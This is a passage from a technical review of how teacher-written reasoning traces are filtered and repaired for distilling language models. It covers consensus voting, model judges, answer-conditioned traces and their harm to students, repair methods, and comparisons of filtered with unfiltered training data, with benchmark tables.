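Liu's mathematical model extends the three-teacher example to a whole benchmark. It needs the models' average accuracy *a*, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the share *s* of wrong answers that land on the tempting one. Each question has its own chance of being solved, drawn from a distribution with mean *a*. A larger ρ spreads these chances further apart, so more questions are easy for every model or hard for every model. The probability that all *M* models give the same wrong answer is then

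$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Liu calls this the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect these errors. For three models with *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.8, the floor is 3.3% if errors are independent and 11.5% if ρ is 0.5. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is 13% in the first case and 22% in the second.

Across seven benchmarks, predictions were off by an average of 2.8 points for the accuracy of the panel's most common answer and 0.9 points for the floor. Assuming a single tempting answer was too simple for MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, where it gave a floor of 41% against a measured 14%. Liu's final version therefore allows several tempting answers. Voting needs no labels, but predicting how accurate the votes will be requires labeling a few hundred questions to measure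 *a* and ρ.

The floor counts errors as a share of all questions. For training data, the share of errors among the unanimous answers matters more, and it can be much larger:

| Benchmark | Panel's top answer wrong | Questions with a unanimous panel | Unanimous and wrong, of all questions | Wrong among unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 85% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | 2.7% | 94% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
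| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 26.6% | 53% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 63.1% | 13% | 3.0% | 23% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.2% | 48% | 14.3% | 30% |

Unanimous answers were better than the panel's usual answers on every benchmark, so none showed the reversal in the worked example, though it could still occur on the hardest questions within a benchmark. On ordinary mathematics, keeping only unanimous answers left about as few errors as filtering with an answer key would. On GPQA, a floor of 3% means that almost a quarter of the unanimous answers were wrong.

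Liu read the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel gave the same answer and was marked wrong. In two, the answer was right but the grader had rejected its form. In another, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kJ/mol and the key gave 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity in a different unit. In a fourth, all four said that a particle in an accelerator makes 2,500 revolutions, while the key says 3,536. The figures differ by a factor of √2, which suggests that every model made the same simplification. Filtering by agreement reinforces this kind of error.

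Liu also compared the panel with four trained graders. Two were process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One scored whole solutions, and one wrote out its verdicts. Each method chose the best of twelve solutions that Qwen3-235B had written. On MATH-500, the panel chose correctly 96.6% of the time, and the graders 92.8% to 95.6%. On GPQA, the panel scored 35.9% and the graders 26.8% to 32.3%. On each benchmark, the panel clearly beat three of the four graders, but its lead over the best one could have been due to chance.

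The graders were trained mainly on mathematics, which probably explains their weakness on science. The panel's members were also stronger and could solve many of the problems themselves. The test scored only final answers, so it gave no credit for detecting bad reasoning behind a right answer, which a step scorer can do but a vote cannot.

The panel also benefited from using different models. The average error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a majority vote over 32 samples from one model scored 43.3%, while one answer from each of the four panel members gave 70.0%. This is compatible with the results of Gorbett and colleagues, whose models chose between true and false, so two models that were both wrong about a claim necessarily agreed. Wrong answers to an open-ended mathematics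 problem can differ.

Liu's last experiment used consensus to filter training data. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K questions, and Liu kept up to two solutions per question that matched a chosen target. The target was the model's own most common answer, the consensus of three other open models, or the answer key. Fine-tuning on the kept solutions raised the model's MATH-500 score by 1.5 points with its own most common answer as the target, 4.5 with the consensus, and 5.5 with the answer key. With a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 9.0, 8.5 and 10.5 points, so the other models' consensus was no longer a better target than the model's own most common answer on this benchmark.

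On GSM8K itself, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse with both kinds of consensus filtering, by 2.3 and 1.3 points, and barely changed with answer-key filtering. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the questions were easy, so models rarely share errors on them. The experiment therefore supports consensus filtering for easy mathematics but doesn't show how it would work where models share errors more often.

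### Abstaining and voting twice

Researchers have tried to make majority voting safer in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on questions without reference answers and earns a reward for matching its own majority answer. They have not tested these remedies on fixed sets of teacher traces.

The simplest remedy is to give no reward when the votes are spread out. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise it gives no reward and penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain.

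With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.7 over five benchmarks when trained with this method, compared with 33.1 with ordinary majority voting. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 49.3 and 41.6. Most of the 7B model's gain came from Minerva, a set of science problems on which training with majority voting became unstable and the model's score collapsed. Removing only the abstention rule lowered the 3B model's score on AIME 2025 from 8.4 to 3.9 but slightly raised its score on the easier AMC problems, from 41.5 to 41.8.

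Abstention can also hurt performance. On Minerva, the 3B model scored 29.5 with abstention and 31.6 with ordinary voting. Yan and colleagues think the model's right answers were split between equivalent forms and slightly different roundings, so few questions passed the threshold and the model got too little positive feedback.

Abstaining protects against scattered guesses but not against a shared misconception. In the three-teacher example, the tempting wrong answer to the hard question would receive about 56% of the votes and the right answer 30%, so the wrong answer would easily pass both thresholds.

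Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, try to address that case by voting twice. The model answers each question 16 times. The researchers then make a temporary copy of the model and train it for one step to lower the probability of the tokens the model was most confident about. The copy answers each question 16 more times. Each candidate answer's score is the harmonic mean of its vote shares in the two rounds, *a* and *b*. This score, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), is low if either share is low.

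Suppose the tempting answer gets 56% of the first vote and 20% of the second, and the right answer gets 30% and 35%. Their scores are 0.29 and 0.32, so the right answer wins, although it would lose if the votes were simply added. If the tempting answer instead got 40% of the second vote, its score would be 0.47 and it would win. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method corrects little when both stages share a strong bias.

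The gains over ordinary majority voting were modest. Trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems without answers, Qwen3-8B averaged 50.9 over eight benchmarks, compared with 50.2 for ordinary voting and 53.5 for training with the answer key. The smaller Llama3.2-3B gained more, from 27.8 to 31.4. Replacing the two-stage vote with an ordinary one while keeping the rest of the method lowered the 8B model's score by only 0.3 points on a smaller set of benchmarks, so most of its improvement came from the other parts of the method.

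These results may not carry over to distillation. In the reinforcement learning algorithm that both groups used, the weight on each rewarded sample grows as fewer samples are rewarded. If a tenth of the samples match the majority answer, each gets three times the weight it would get if half matched. A weak majority therefore has an unusually large effect. Ordinary fine-tuning gives each kept trace the same weight, so abstaining may matter less. Abstention is still simple to apply to stored traces, whereas voting twice requires access to the teacher's parameters, which a developer using a proprietary teacher doesn't have.

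### What agreement costs

Filtering by agreement removes data even when it removes no errors. Kajitsuka and colleagues measured the effect of this loss on BIG-Bench Hard. After using an answer key to remove every trace with a wrong answer, they trained students on the remaining examples and, separately, on only the examples whose questions both teachers in a pair had solved. Each score is an average over 15 tasks and four student sizes.

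| Teacher | Examples lost | All correct examples | Only questions both teachers solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (small) | 4.8% | 67.5 | 65.7 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (large) | 12.7% | 68.0 | 64.3 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (short reasoning) | 6.7% | 68.1 | 64.9 | −3.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (long reasoning) | 7.0% | 69.1 | 66.1 | −3.0 |

The filter lowered student accuracy for all four teachers, and the drop was largest for the teacher that lost the most data. Every example it removed had a correct answer, so the filter could only reduce φ. The removed examples answered questions that one teacher failed to solve, and these are among the most useful examples the other teacher can supply. In Dyck Languages, the bracket-closing task, the filter kept only 44 of the larger teacher's 90 examples.

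This experiment shows that a developer with an answer key should not also require two teachers to agree. Without an answer key, filtering by agreement would also remove some wrong traces, a benefit the experiment does not measure. Four averages are also too few to establish an exact relationship between data lost and accuracy lost.

### Judges

A model judge reads the trace, so in principle it can reject a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (Lei, Tan et al., 2025) uses a judge this way in a method called QR-Distill. The teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answers each question in six styles, such as writing pseudocode or working backwards from the answer. The filter first drops traces whose answers do not match the key. A language model then checks the remaining traces for invented or spurious steps, and the filter keeps only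 the traces that the model marks as logically valid.

The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter students with and without both stages. They tested the students on ARC (school science), ANLI (whether a statement follows from a passage) and a set of questions about dates.

| | ARC | ANLI | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own accuracy | 91.5 | 70.1 | 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B, both filter stages | 80.3 | 55.8 | 73.4 |
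| Mistral-7B, no filter | 78.0 | 53.0 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-7B, both filter stages | 78.1 | 51.5 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-7B, no filter | 68.0 | 31.1 | 69.2 |

Filtering helped in every case, but the experiment removed both filtering stages together, so it does not show how much the judge contributed. If the teacher was as accurate on the training questions as on the test questions, about 30% of its unfiltered ANLI traces had wrong answers, and the first stage alone would remove them. Gemma's collapse on ANLI is also hard to interpret, because its score fell just as far, to 30.2, when the researchers kept the filter but removed the router that assigns traces to students. Training on this task may have been unstable.

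Judges can also grade steps individually, which makes it easier to find where a solution goes wrong. A common rule, which Liu used for the two process reward models, gives a solution the score of its worst step. This rule penalizes long traces. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, it has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one step in a trace with 50 sound steps. The rule would also discard traces in which the teacher made an error and then corrected it.

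### When the judge resembles the teacher

A judge that shares a teacher's misconception will accept the traces that contain it. Suppose the judge solves the hard question in the three-teacher example itself and keeps the traces that match its own answer. If the judge is the same model as the teacher, it keeps 56% of the traces with the tempting answer and 30% of the right ones, so filtering raises the share of wrong traces from 70% to 78%. If the judge is a stronger model that gives the right answer 80% of the time and the tempting answer 16% of the time, filtering lowers the share to 27%.

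Kim and colleagues tested judges of this kind by using each company's most accurate model as the answer key for the other models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and this effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they could not solve. A filter with a weak judge would therefore discard a strong teacher's correct answers to the hardest questions.

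Having a model rate its own solutions did not work well either. In Liu's experiments, Qwen3-235B rated its twelve solutions to each problem from 0 to 10. Picking the highest-rated solution was worse than taking the most common answer on five of seven benchmarks, including GPQA, where it scored 26.3% against 33.3%. The result was similar when DeepSeek-V3.2 judged its own solutions. Liu used a single plain prompt and accepts that a better one could narrow the gap.

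The evidence suggests that a judge's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from a different family, though a different family should also help. Gorbett and colleagues found that more accurate readers shared fewer errors, while changing families barely reduced shared errors.

Judges that compare two traces are also biased toward whichever comes first. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter judge on its own past judgments of answers to questions about images. They showed it each pair of answers in both orders and kept the pair only if it chose the better answer both times, so a judge that always picked the first answer would fail on every pair. After four rounds, the judge's accuracy on one benchmark had risen from 38% to 54%, though this gain reflects the whole training method, not just the order check.

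For questions with short answers, Lin and colleagues defined the better answer as the model's own most common answer, provided it appeared in at least five responses. The order check can remove a preference for position, but if the model's most common answer is a misconception, the judge learns to prefer it in either order.

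## Repairing and rewriting traces

Answer filtering drops every question the teacher never solves, and extra sampling does not always help. In *HEAL*, by Zhang and colleagues, the teacher Qwen3-32B failed on about 13% of hard AIME 2025 problems even with 64 attempts at each. To keep such questions, a developer has to edit the failed traces or help a model write new ones.

The simplest way to help a teacher is to put the correct answer in the prompt, as STaR does. The resulting trace almost always passes an answer filter. But if teacher B in the car example were given the answer 40, it could easily write the same false positive that it wrote by accident.

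### Changing only the prompt

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much this kind of help harms the student. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, wrote traces for the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They drew two samples per problem under each prompt, kept the first correct trace, and used only the 935 problems that had a correct trace under both. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with identical settings and tested both students without giving them the answers.

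| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-conditioned traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |

The scores are averages over three training runs, and the MATH-500 loss was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in each. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before training, so only the answer-conditioned traces lowered its score, and they lowered it substantially. The answer-blind and answer-conditioned sets both contained only correct answers, so an answer filter could not have told them apart.

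The answer-conditioned traces were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test whether length caused the loss, the researchers cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student, which scored 95.0.

The weaker student produced no answer within the token limit on 7.4% of the MATH-500 questions, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On questions that both students answered, the weaker student was still 9.5 points less accurate. Its solutions were about 29% longer, although it had trained on shorter traces.

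The two differences on multiple-choice tests are within the noise, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to tasks that require a derivation. But the students had trained only on mathematics. Although the damage from this training did not spread to multiple-choice questions, answer-conditioned traces written for such questions could still be harmful.

### One line near the start

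The correct answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces, compared with 26.6% of the answer-blind traces. The student trained on the answer-conditioned traces also stated its final answer this early more often, in 48.7% of its MATH-500 solutions compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. Among the solutions it got wrong, the figure was 74%.

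To test whether these traces caused the damage, the researchers split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it later or never. They trained a student on each group. Problems with early answers might be easier, so they also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems.

| Problems | Answer-blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Loss |
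|---|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| 497 with a late answer or none | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

These MATH-500 scores come from one training run. In two further runs, the student with late answers scored 13 and 18 points higher than the one with early answers, compared with 22 in this run.

In each of the 438 early traces, the researchers then deleted the line where the answer first appeared. This removed about 1.4% of a typical trace and raised the student's score from 64.2 to 88.8, recovering 83% of the loss. The remaining text still came from a prompt that asked for reasoning towards a known answer, so most of the harm in these traces came from stating the answer early rather than from other flaws in the reasoning.

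The wording of the prompt also affects the student's score. When the prompt contained the answer but instructed the model to derive it from scratch and state it only at the end, the student scored 90.7. With two prompts that contained the answer and a neutral instruction, it scored 93.7 and 94.3. Including the answer lowers the score by about a point, and the instruction to reason towards it accounts for nearly all the rest of the drop.

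Putting the answer in a teacher's prompt can also mislead the teacher if the answer is wrong. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one. The teacher ended with that wrong answer 59.1% of the time, four to five times as often as a teacher that had a tuned prompt in place of the answer. Errors in the answer key therefore do more harm when the teacher sees the key. In the earlier example with 5% wrong keys, one sample per question left only about 0.2% of the kept traces matching a wrong key. If a teacher with the key in its prompt follows wrong keys 59% of the time and right ones 95% of the time, 3.2% of the kept traces will end in a wrong answer.

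### Rescuing only the failed questions

Developers usually show a model the answer only after ordinary sampling has failed, as in STaR, whereas Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems unaided. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a version closer to practice, combining the correct answer-blind traces with answer-conditioned traces for the questions the model had failed. Those questions made up 45.8% of the combined data. A student trained on all of it scored 91.2 on MATH-500, and one trained without the failed questions scored 95.2. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher and student, the failed questions made up 27.6% of the data, and the scores were 90.7 with them and 92.2 without.

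Leaving out the failed questions therefore gave scores 4.0 and 1.5 points higher than rescuing them this way. Qwen3-8B had little room to improve on this test, so extra questions could hardly have helped it. The 7B model started at 79.6 and had more room, but the rescued questions did not help it either.

A developer can estimate the risk before training. The teacher attempts a sample of questions under both prompts, and the developer subtracts the share of early answers under the answer-blind prompt from the share under the answer-conditioned one. The difference is 20.8 points for Qwen3-8B. Across eight reasoning models from four families, each trained on its own traces, this difference had a 0.96 correlation with the number of points the model later lost on MATH-500. It ranged from −0.2 for a Llama-based model that lost 1.2 points to 26.6 for Qwen3-4B, which lost 29.2. The researchers predicted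 a loss of 17.4 points for an Nvidia model before training it, and it lost 17.6. They predicted a loss of 24.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 29.8.

With only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The researchers left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students fell below 5% accuracy.

The harm also appeared with other students and in code. Answer-conditioned traces from the Nvidia model and from GLM-Z1-9B, which is from a fourth model family, lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points. A smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, lost an average of 6.9 points when trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, but the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0. In programming, where the prompt contained a reference solution and every kept trace passed its tests, the loss was 9.5 points on the MBPP+ exercises.

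### A diagnosis that leaks into the reasoning

*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) reports a more visible form of the same problem. Its teacher, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, read 18,388 case reports, each with its confirmed diagnosis, and explained how the evidence led to that diagnosis. The teacher was told to keep the diagnosis for the end, but it often wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" in the middle of its reasoning.

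A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on these traces and then diagnosed 2,000 new cases without the labels. It wrote a "ground truth" phrase in 33.9% of them. The disease it named there was wrong 89.1% of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases its final diagnosis was the same wrong disease.

Singh and colleagues trained a second student on the same traces after a pattern-matching program had deleted these phrases.

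| Model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 6.9% |
| Teacher, without the diagnosis in its prompt | 15.5% |
| Student, traces as written | 17.2% |
| Student, phrases deleted | 19.6% |

Only the student trained on the edited traces, not the one trained on the originals, beat the teacher by a statistically significant margin. Deleting a sentence or two per trace thus produced the gain over the teacher, much as deleting one line recovered most of the loss in mathematics.

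The gain was small and came from diseases with many training cases. Among the rarest quarter, the teacher was slightly ahead, at 14.8% against 13.3%. A keyword search that returned the diagnosis of the most similar training case was right 39% of the time, about twice as often as the best model. Each student comes from a single training run. The study did not train a student on traces written without the diagnosis, so it cannot show that revealing the diagnosis was worthwhile. The program searched for only one family of phrases, and a teacher can reveal a label in many other ways.

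### Helping only where the trace fails

Zhang and colleagues got much better results from answer-conditioned traces. Their teacher attempted 919 older AIME problems 30 times each. For problems it solved in fewer than half of its attempts, it tried 30 more times with the answer in the prompt. For problems it solved at most once, the researchers repaired its wrong traces. They found the step in the first third of each trace where the teacher's uncertainty about the next token rose most sharply, went back one step, and had the teacher continue from there with access to the answer.

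They then filtered the answer-conditioned traces for shortcuts with a ratio for each step:

$$R_t = \frac{\text{perplexity of step } t}{-\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, steps } 1 \text{ to } t) + 0.01}$$

The numerator is high when the teacher gives the step a low probability, and the denominator is low when the answer is almost certain after the step. For example, a step with a perplexity of 8 that leaves the answer with a probability of 95% has a ratio of about 130, while a routine step with a perplexity of 1.5 that leaves the answer at 5% has a ratio of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues scored each trace by its largest peak, ignoring the last two steps, and discarded the top 20%. A real insight can also have a low probability and make the answer almost certain, so the filter will discard some good traces.

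Students trained in three stages, first on unaided traces, then with answer-conditioned traces added, and finally with the repaired traces added. Qwen2.5-14B's average over five benchmarks rose from 40.6 before training to 58.9 after it, compared with 51.1 for rejection sampling with the same number of teacher samples. On AIME 2024 it scored 54.0, compared with 34.2 for rejection sampling, 42.1 without the shortcut filter, and 42.3 without the local repairs.

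Even the unfiltered version beat rejection sampling, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but the students differed. Qwen2.5-14B scored 19.2 on AIME 2024 before training and had far more to gain from hard problems than Qwen3-8B had on MATH-500. The staged training also contributed, since mixing all the data lowered the score to 43.3. Each of the three parts appears to add about 11 points, and Zhang and colleagues report variation between repeated tests of a model but not between training runs, so it is unclear which part matters most.

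Another approach hides the answer from the teacher, the model that writes the reasoning. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026), a second model, the tutor, has a reference solution and checks the teacher's work as the teacher writes. When an attempt fails, the tutor finds the last paragraph that made progress, and a program deletes everything after it. The tutor then writes a hint in the teacher's style, and the teacher continues from there. The weakest hint names only the next goal, and the strongest carries out the one step where the teacher is stuck. Hints get stronger when the teacher stalls and weaker when it makes progress.

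The teacher often ignored the hints, either ending its reasoning at once or starting the next paragraph with a word like "Wait" and returning to its old approach. The researchers therefore blocked such words, and the marker that ends the reasoning, for the first 200 tokens after each hint.

The procedure completed traces for 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, 768 of them without hints. The table compares students trained on different data from the same teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Proof scores are out of 7, and each student made 1,440 proof attempts.

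| Training data | Traces | AIME 2024–2026 | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, right and wrong | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided, correct only | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 |
| All completed traces | 2,130 | 61.5 | 1.21 | 25 |
| Completed, damaged traces removed | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 |
| Completed, damaged and over-hinted traces removed | 1,790 | 64.2 | 1.14 | 45 |

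Most of the damage in the removed traces came from a step that compressed overlong text. Over-hinted traces had received the strongest hints without making progress. Removing them barely changed the scores but raised the number of proof attempts that ended on their own from 820 to 927. A repair process therefore needs its own filter, which can be built from records of how each repair went.

The gain over unaided traces is clear on both tests. The 0.11 lead over correct-only traces in mean proof score could be due to chance, and the correct-only student trained on fewer than half as many traces.

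### Pointing out the error

A model that continues a faulty solution tends to carry its errors forward. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The researchers took 85 wrong solutions by the student to problems that the teacher solved at least half the time, cut each solution at several points, and had the teacher continue from each cut. The teacher was right 82% of the time when it started from scratch. When it continued from the last cut, it was right 29% of the time and ended with the student's wrong answer 35% of the time. Its accuracy stayed at 93% or above when it continued correct solutions, so the length of the text did not cause the drop in accuracy.

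Yet the teacher could still find errors in the same texts. When the researchers asked it to list the mistakes without giving it the correct answer, 73% to 81% of those it listed were real, according to a third model that had the answer. This share was about as high where the teacher's continuations usually failed as where they usually succeeded. It does not account for mistakes the teacher missed.

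This suggests repairing a trace by asking for a critique first and a new solution second. The researchers tested the idea in on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own solutions to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher lists the errors in a wrong solution with a short fix for each. The student uses the list to rewrite everything after the last error, then trains on the rewritten part without seeing the list. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised the average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.7 for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 34.8 to 38.9 for a smaller one.

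The feedback contained the critique and the correct answer. Removing the answer lowered the larger student's average by 0.9 points, while removing the critique lowered it by 5.9, to below the score for ordinary on-policy distillation. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' result under a different training method. The student does not train on the part before the rewrite, because it contains the errors. A developer using supervised fine-tuning could do the same by excluding the faulty opening from the loss.

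### Merging failed and successful attempts

Deng and colleagues keep the wrong traces and put them to use. Their method, Trajectory Fusion, joins one or more wrong attempts to a correct one, with a stock phrase between attempts to signal that the previous one failed. The number of wrong attempts included is

$$k = \min(k_{\max}, \lfloor \alpha\, r\, u \rfloor)$$

where *r* is the share of the teacher's 16 attempts that were wrong, *u* is the number of different wrong answers, and α is a constant. With α = 1, a question with 8 wrong attempts and four different wrong answers gets two of them. A question with 12 wrong attempts that all give the same answer gets none, and its training example is an ordinary correct trace. The rule therefore favours slips over misconceptions.

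The comparison with rejection sampling used the same questions and the same correct traces. LLaMA3-8B averaged 34.0 over six mathematics benchmarks with 15,000 examples, compared with 27.9 for rejection sampling, and 41.3 compared with 38.8 with 100,000. DeepSeekMath-7B gained 3.0 and 2.1 points at these two sizes. The advantage also held for long reasoning traces, where a Qwen2.5-Math-7B student scored 90.4 on MATH-500, compared with 88.4 for rejection sampling.

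Varied wrong attempts helped more than repeated ones. With the same average number of wrong attempts per example, LLaMA3-8B scored 43.2 on MATH when the attempts reached different wrong answers and 40.7 when they reached the most common one.

This result is surprising because the fine-tuning loss also trains the student to write the wrong attempts. The phrases that follow those attempts may teach it to abandon a bad line of reasoning, and the trained models did write more such phrases on MATH. The final trace, though marked correct, can still be a false positive.

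### Correcting the student's own mistakes

The methods described so far, apart from on-policy distillation, repair what the teacher wrote. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) starts from what the student gets wrong. The student answers each question five times. If at least three answers are wrong and at least 80% of the wrong ones agree, the failure is "stubborn", which corresponds to a misconception. If at least three are wrong but fewer than 80% of the wrong ones agree, it is "inconsistent". If only one or two are wrong, it is "sporadic".

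The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then gets a prompt suited to the type of failure. For stubborn failures it addresses the mistaken idea from several angles, for inconsistent ones it supplies a structured method, and for sporadic ones it changes as little as possible. It writes five corrections, and a filter removes those with wrong answers. From the rest, the researchers choose the correction whose first eight sentences after the student's error are most probable under the student. In 90% of the training examples, the student's wrong attempt is part of the prompt, so the student is not trained to reproduce it in full.

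With 88,900 examples, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.7 over five mathematics benchmarks and DeepSeek-Math-7B averaged 80.6. The best competing method scored 77.3 and 78.8, though it was ahead on MATH, the hardest of the five. Smaller runs on identical sets of questions give a better idea of what each part contributes:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| New teacher solutions, without the student's attempt | 75.9 | 78.1 |
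| Targeted corrections, one chosen at random | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Targeted corrections, most probable for the student | 79.0 | 80.0 |

Random targeted corrections were less than a point better than ordinary teacher solutions. Using one prompt for every type of failure lowered the Llama average from 79.0 to 72.9, below the score for ordinary solutions. The method also depends on the teacher finding where the student first went wrong, which it did correctly in 88% of 50 audited traces.

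### Which repair to try first

None of these experiments compared all the repairs on the same questions, so any ranking is a judgment drawn from separate results. A developer could reasonably try them in this order:

1. **Sample again without the answer**, first from the same teacher and then from a different one. This adds no artificial text to the traces, and the extra cost is only computing time.
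2. **Give local help.** Cut the trace back to the last sound step and supply a hint or a critique, preferably from a model that holds the reference solution, so that the writer does not see it. Discard repairs that needed the strongest hints and still made no progress.
3. **Use failures on questions the teacher can solve.** Merging different wrong attempts with a correct one needs no further sampling. Correcting the student's own errors costs more, and it is worth the expense only if the corrections fit the type of failure.
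4. **Show the answer only as a last resort.** Use a neutral or derive-first instruction, and delete early statements of the answer and phrases that mention a known label. Compare the share of early answers with that of answer-blind traces before training.
5. **Drop the question** if the only remaining option is to ask the teacher for reasoning that reaches a given answer.

Dropping questions is easiest to justify when the student already does well on similar ones. For a weak student and very hard problems, Zhang and colleagues' results support keeping filtered repairs. The developer can check this by training one small student with the repaired traces and another without them.

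## Whether filtering improves the student's accuracy

A filter can remove most of a teacher's errors without making the student more accurate, because it also shrinks the dataset and changes the mix of questions. Either change can lower the student's accuracy as much as the errors did. To find out whether a filter helps, a developer has to train students on filtered and unfiltered data and compare their scores. Researchers who have done this disagree, partly because they compared different things.

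### How to compare filtered and unfiltered data

If a teacher has written 60,000 traces and a filter keeps 30,000, the developer could train one student on the filtered traces, another on 30,000 chosen at random, and a third on all 60,000.

Comparing the filtered set with the random half shows whether the filter picks better training material than chance does. Both students see the same amount of data, so this comparison suits a developer who is short of training time. Comparing the filtered set with the full set shows whether a developer who already has 60,000 traces should throw half of them away. If *F*, *R* and *U* are the scores of the students trained on the filtered, random and unfiltered sets, then

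$$F-U=(F-R)-(U-R)$$

*F* − *R* is the gain from choosing examples well, and *U* − *R* is the gain from having more data. If the second gain is larger, a student trained on the full set will be more accurate than one trained on the filtered set, even if the filter chooses well.

Beating the random half does not prove that removing errors caused the gain, because the filter may also have changed the mixture of questions. Answer filtering, for example, favours easy questions. A fourth student would separate the two effects by training on as many traces per question as the filter kept, drawn at random from right and wrong traces alike. None of the studies below trained such a student.

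The students should also get the same number of parameter updates, since Kajitsuka and colleagues found that a mismatch in updates can look like an effect of the data. Training one student per data set is rarely enough. If identical training runs differ by a standard deviation of σ points, the difference between two averages of *m* runs has a standard error of σ√(2/*m*). With σ = 1, it takes eight runs per data set for a true difference of one point to equal two standard errors.

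### The OpenThoughts experiment

Guha and colleagues trained the first three of these students for their OpenThoughts project. For each subject, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and sampled 31,600 of the answers that passed to train the same 7-billion-parameter student as in their other experiments. One unfiltered baseline used a random half of the answers, and another used all of them. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5.

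| Answers used for training | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Verified by a model | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| Majority answer | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Chosen by a text classifier | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest answers | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| English only | 41.1 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
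| No long paragraphs | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |

On mathematics data, no filter beat the random half. Model verification scored 1.6 points lower than the random half overall and 3.4 points lower on the mathematics benchmarks alone.

The filters worked best on code data. Most of them beat the random half, and the text classifier matched the full set with half the data. Verification gained 0.9 points from choosing well but lost 2.4 from having less data, so the verified set scored 1.5 points below the full one. The researchers had trained the classifier to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers to programming problems from those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so it favoured answers that looked like R1's, whether or not the code was correct.

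On science data the full set scored highest, and verification scored lowest of all.

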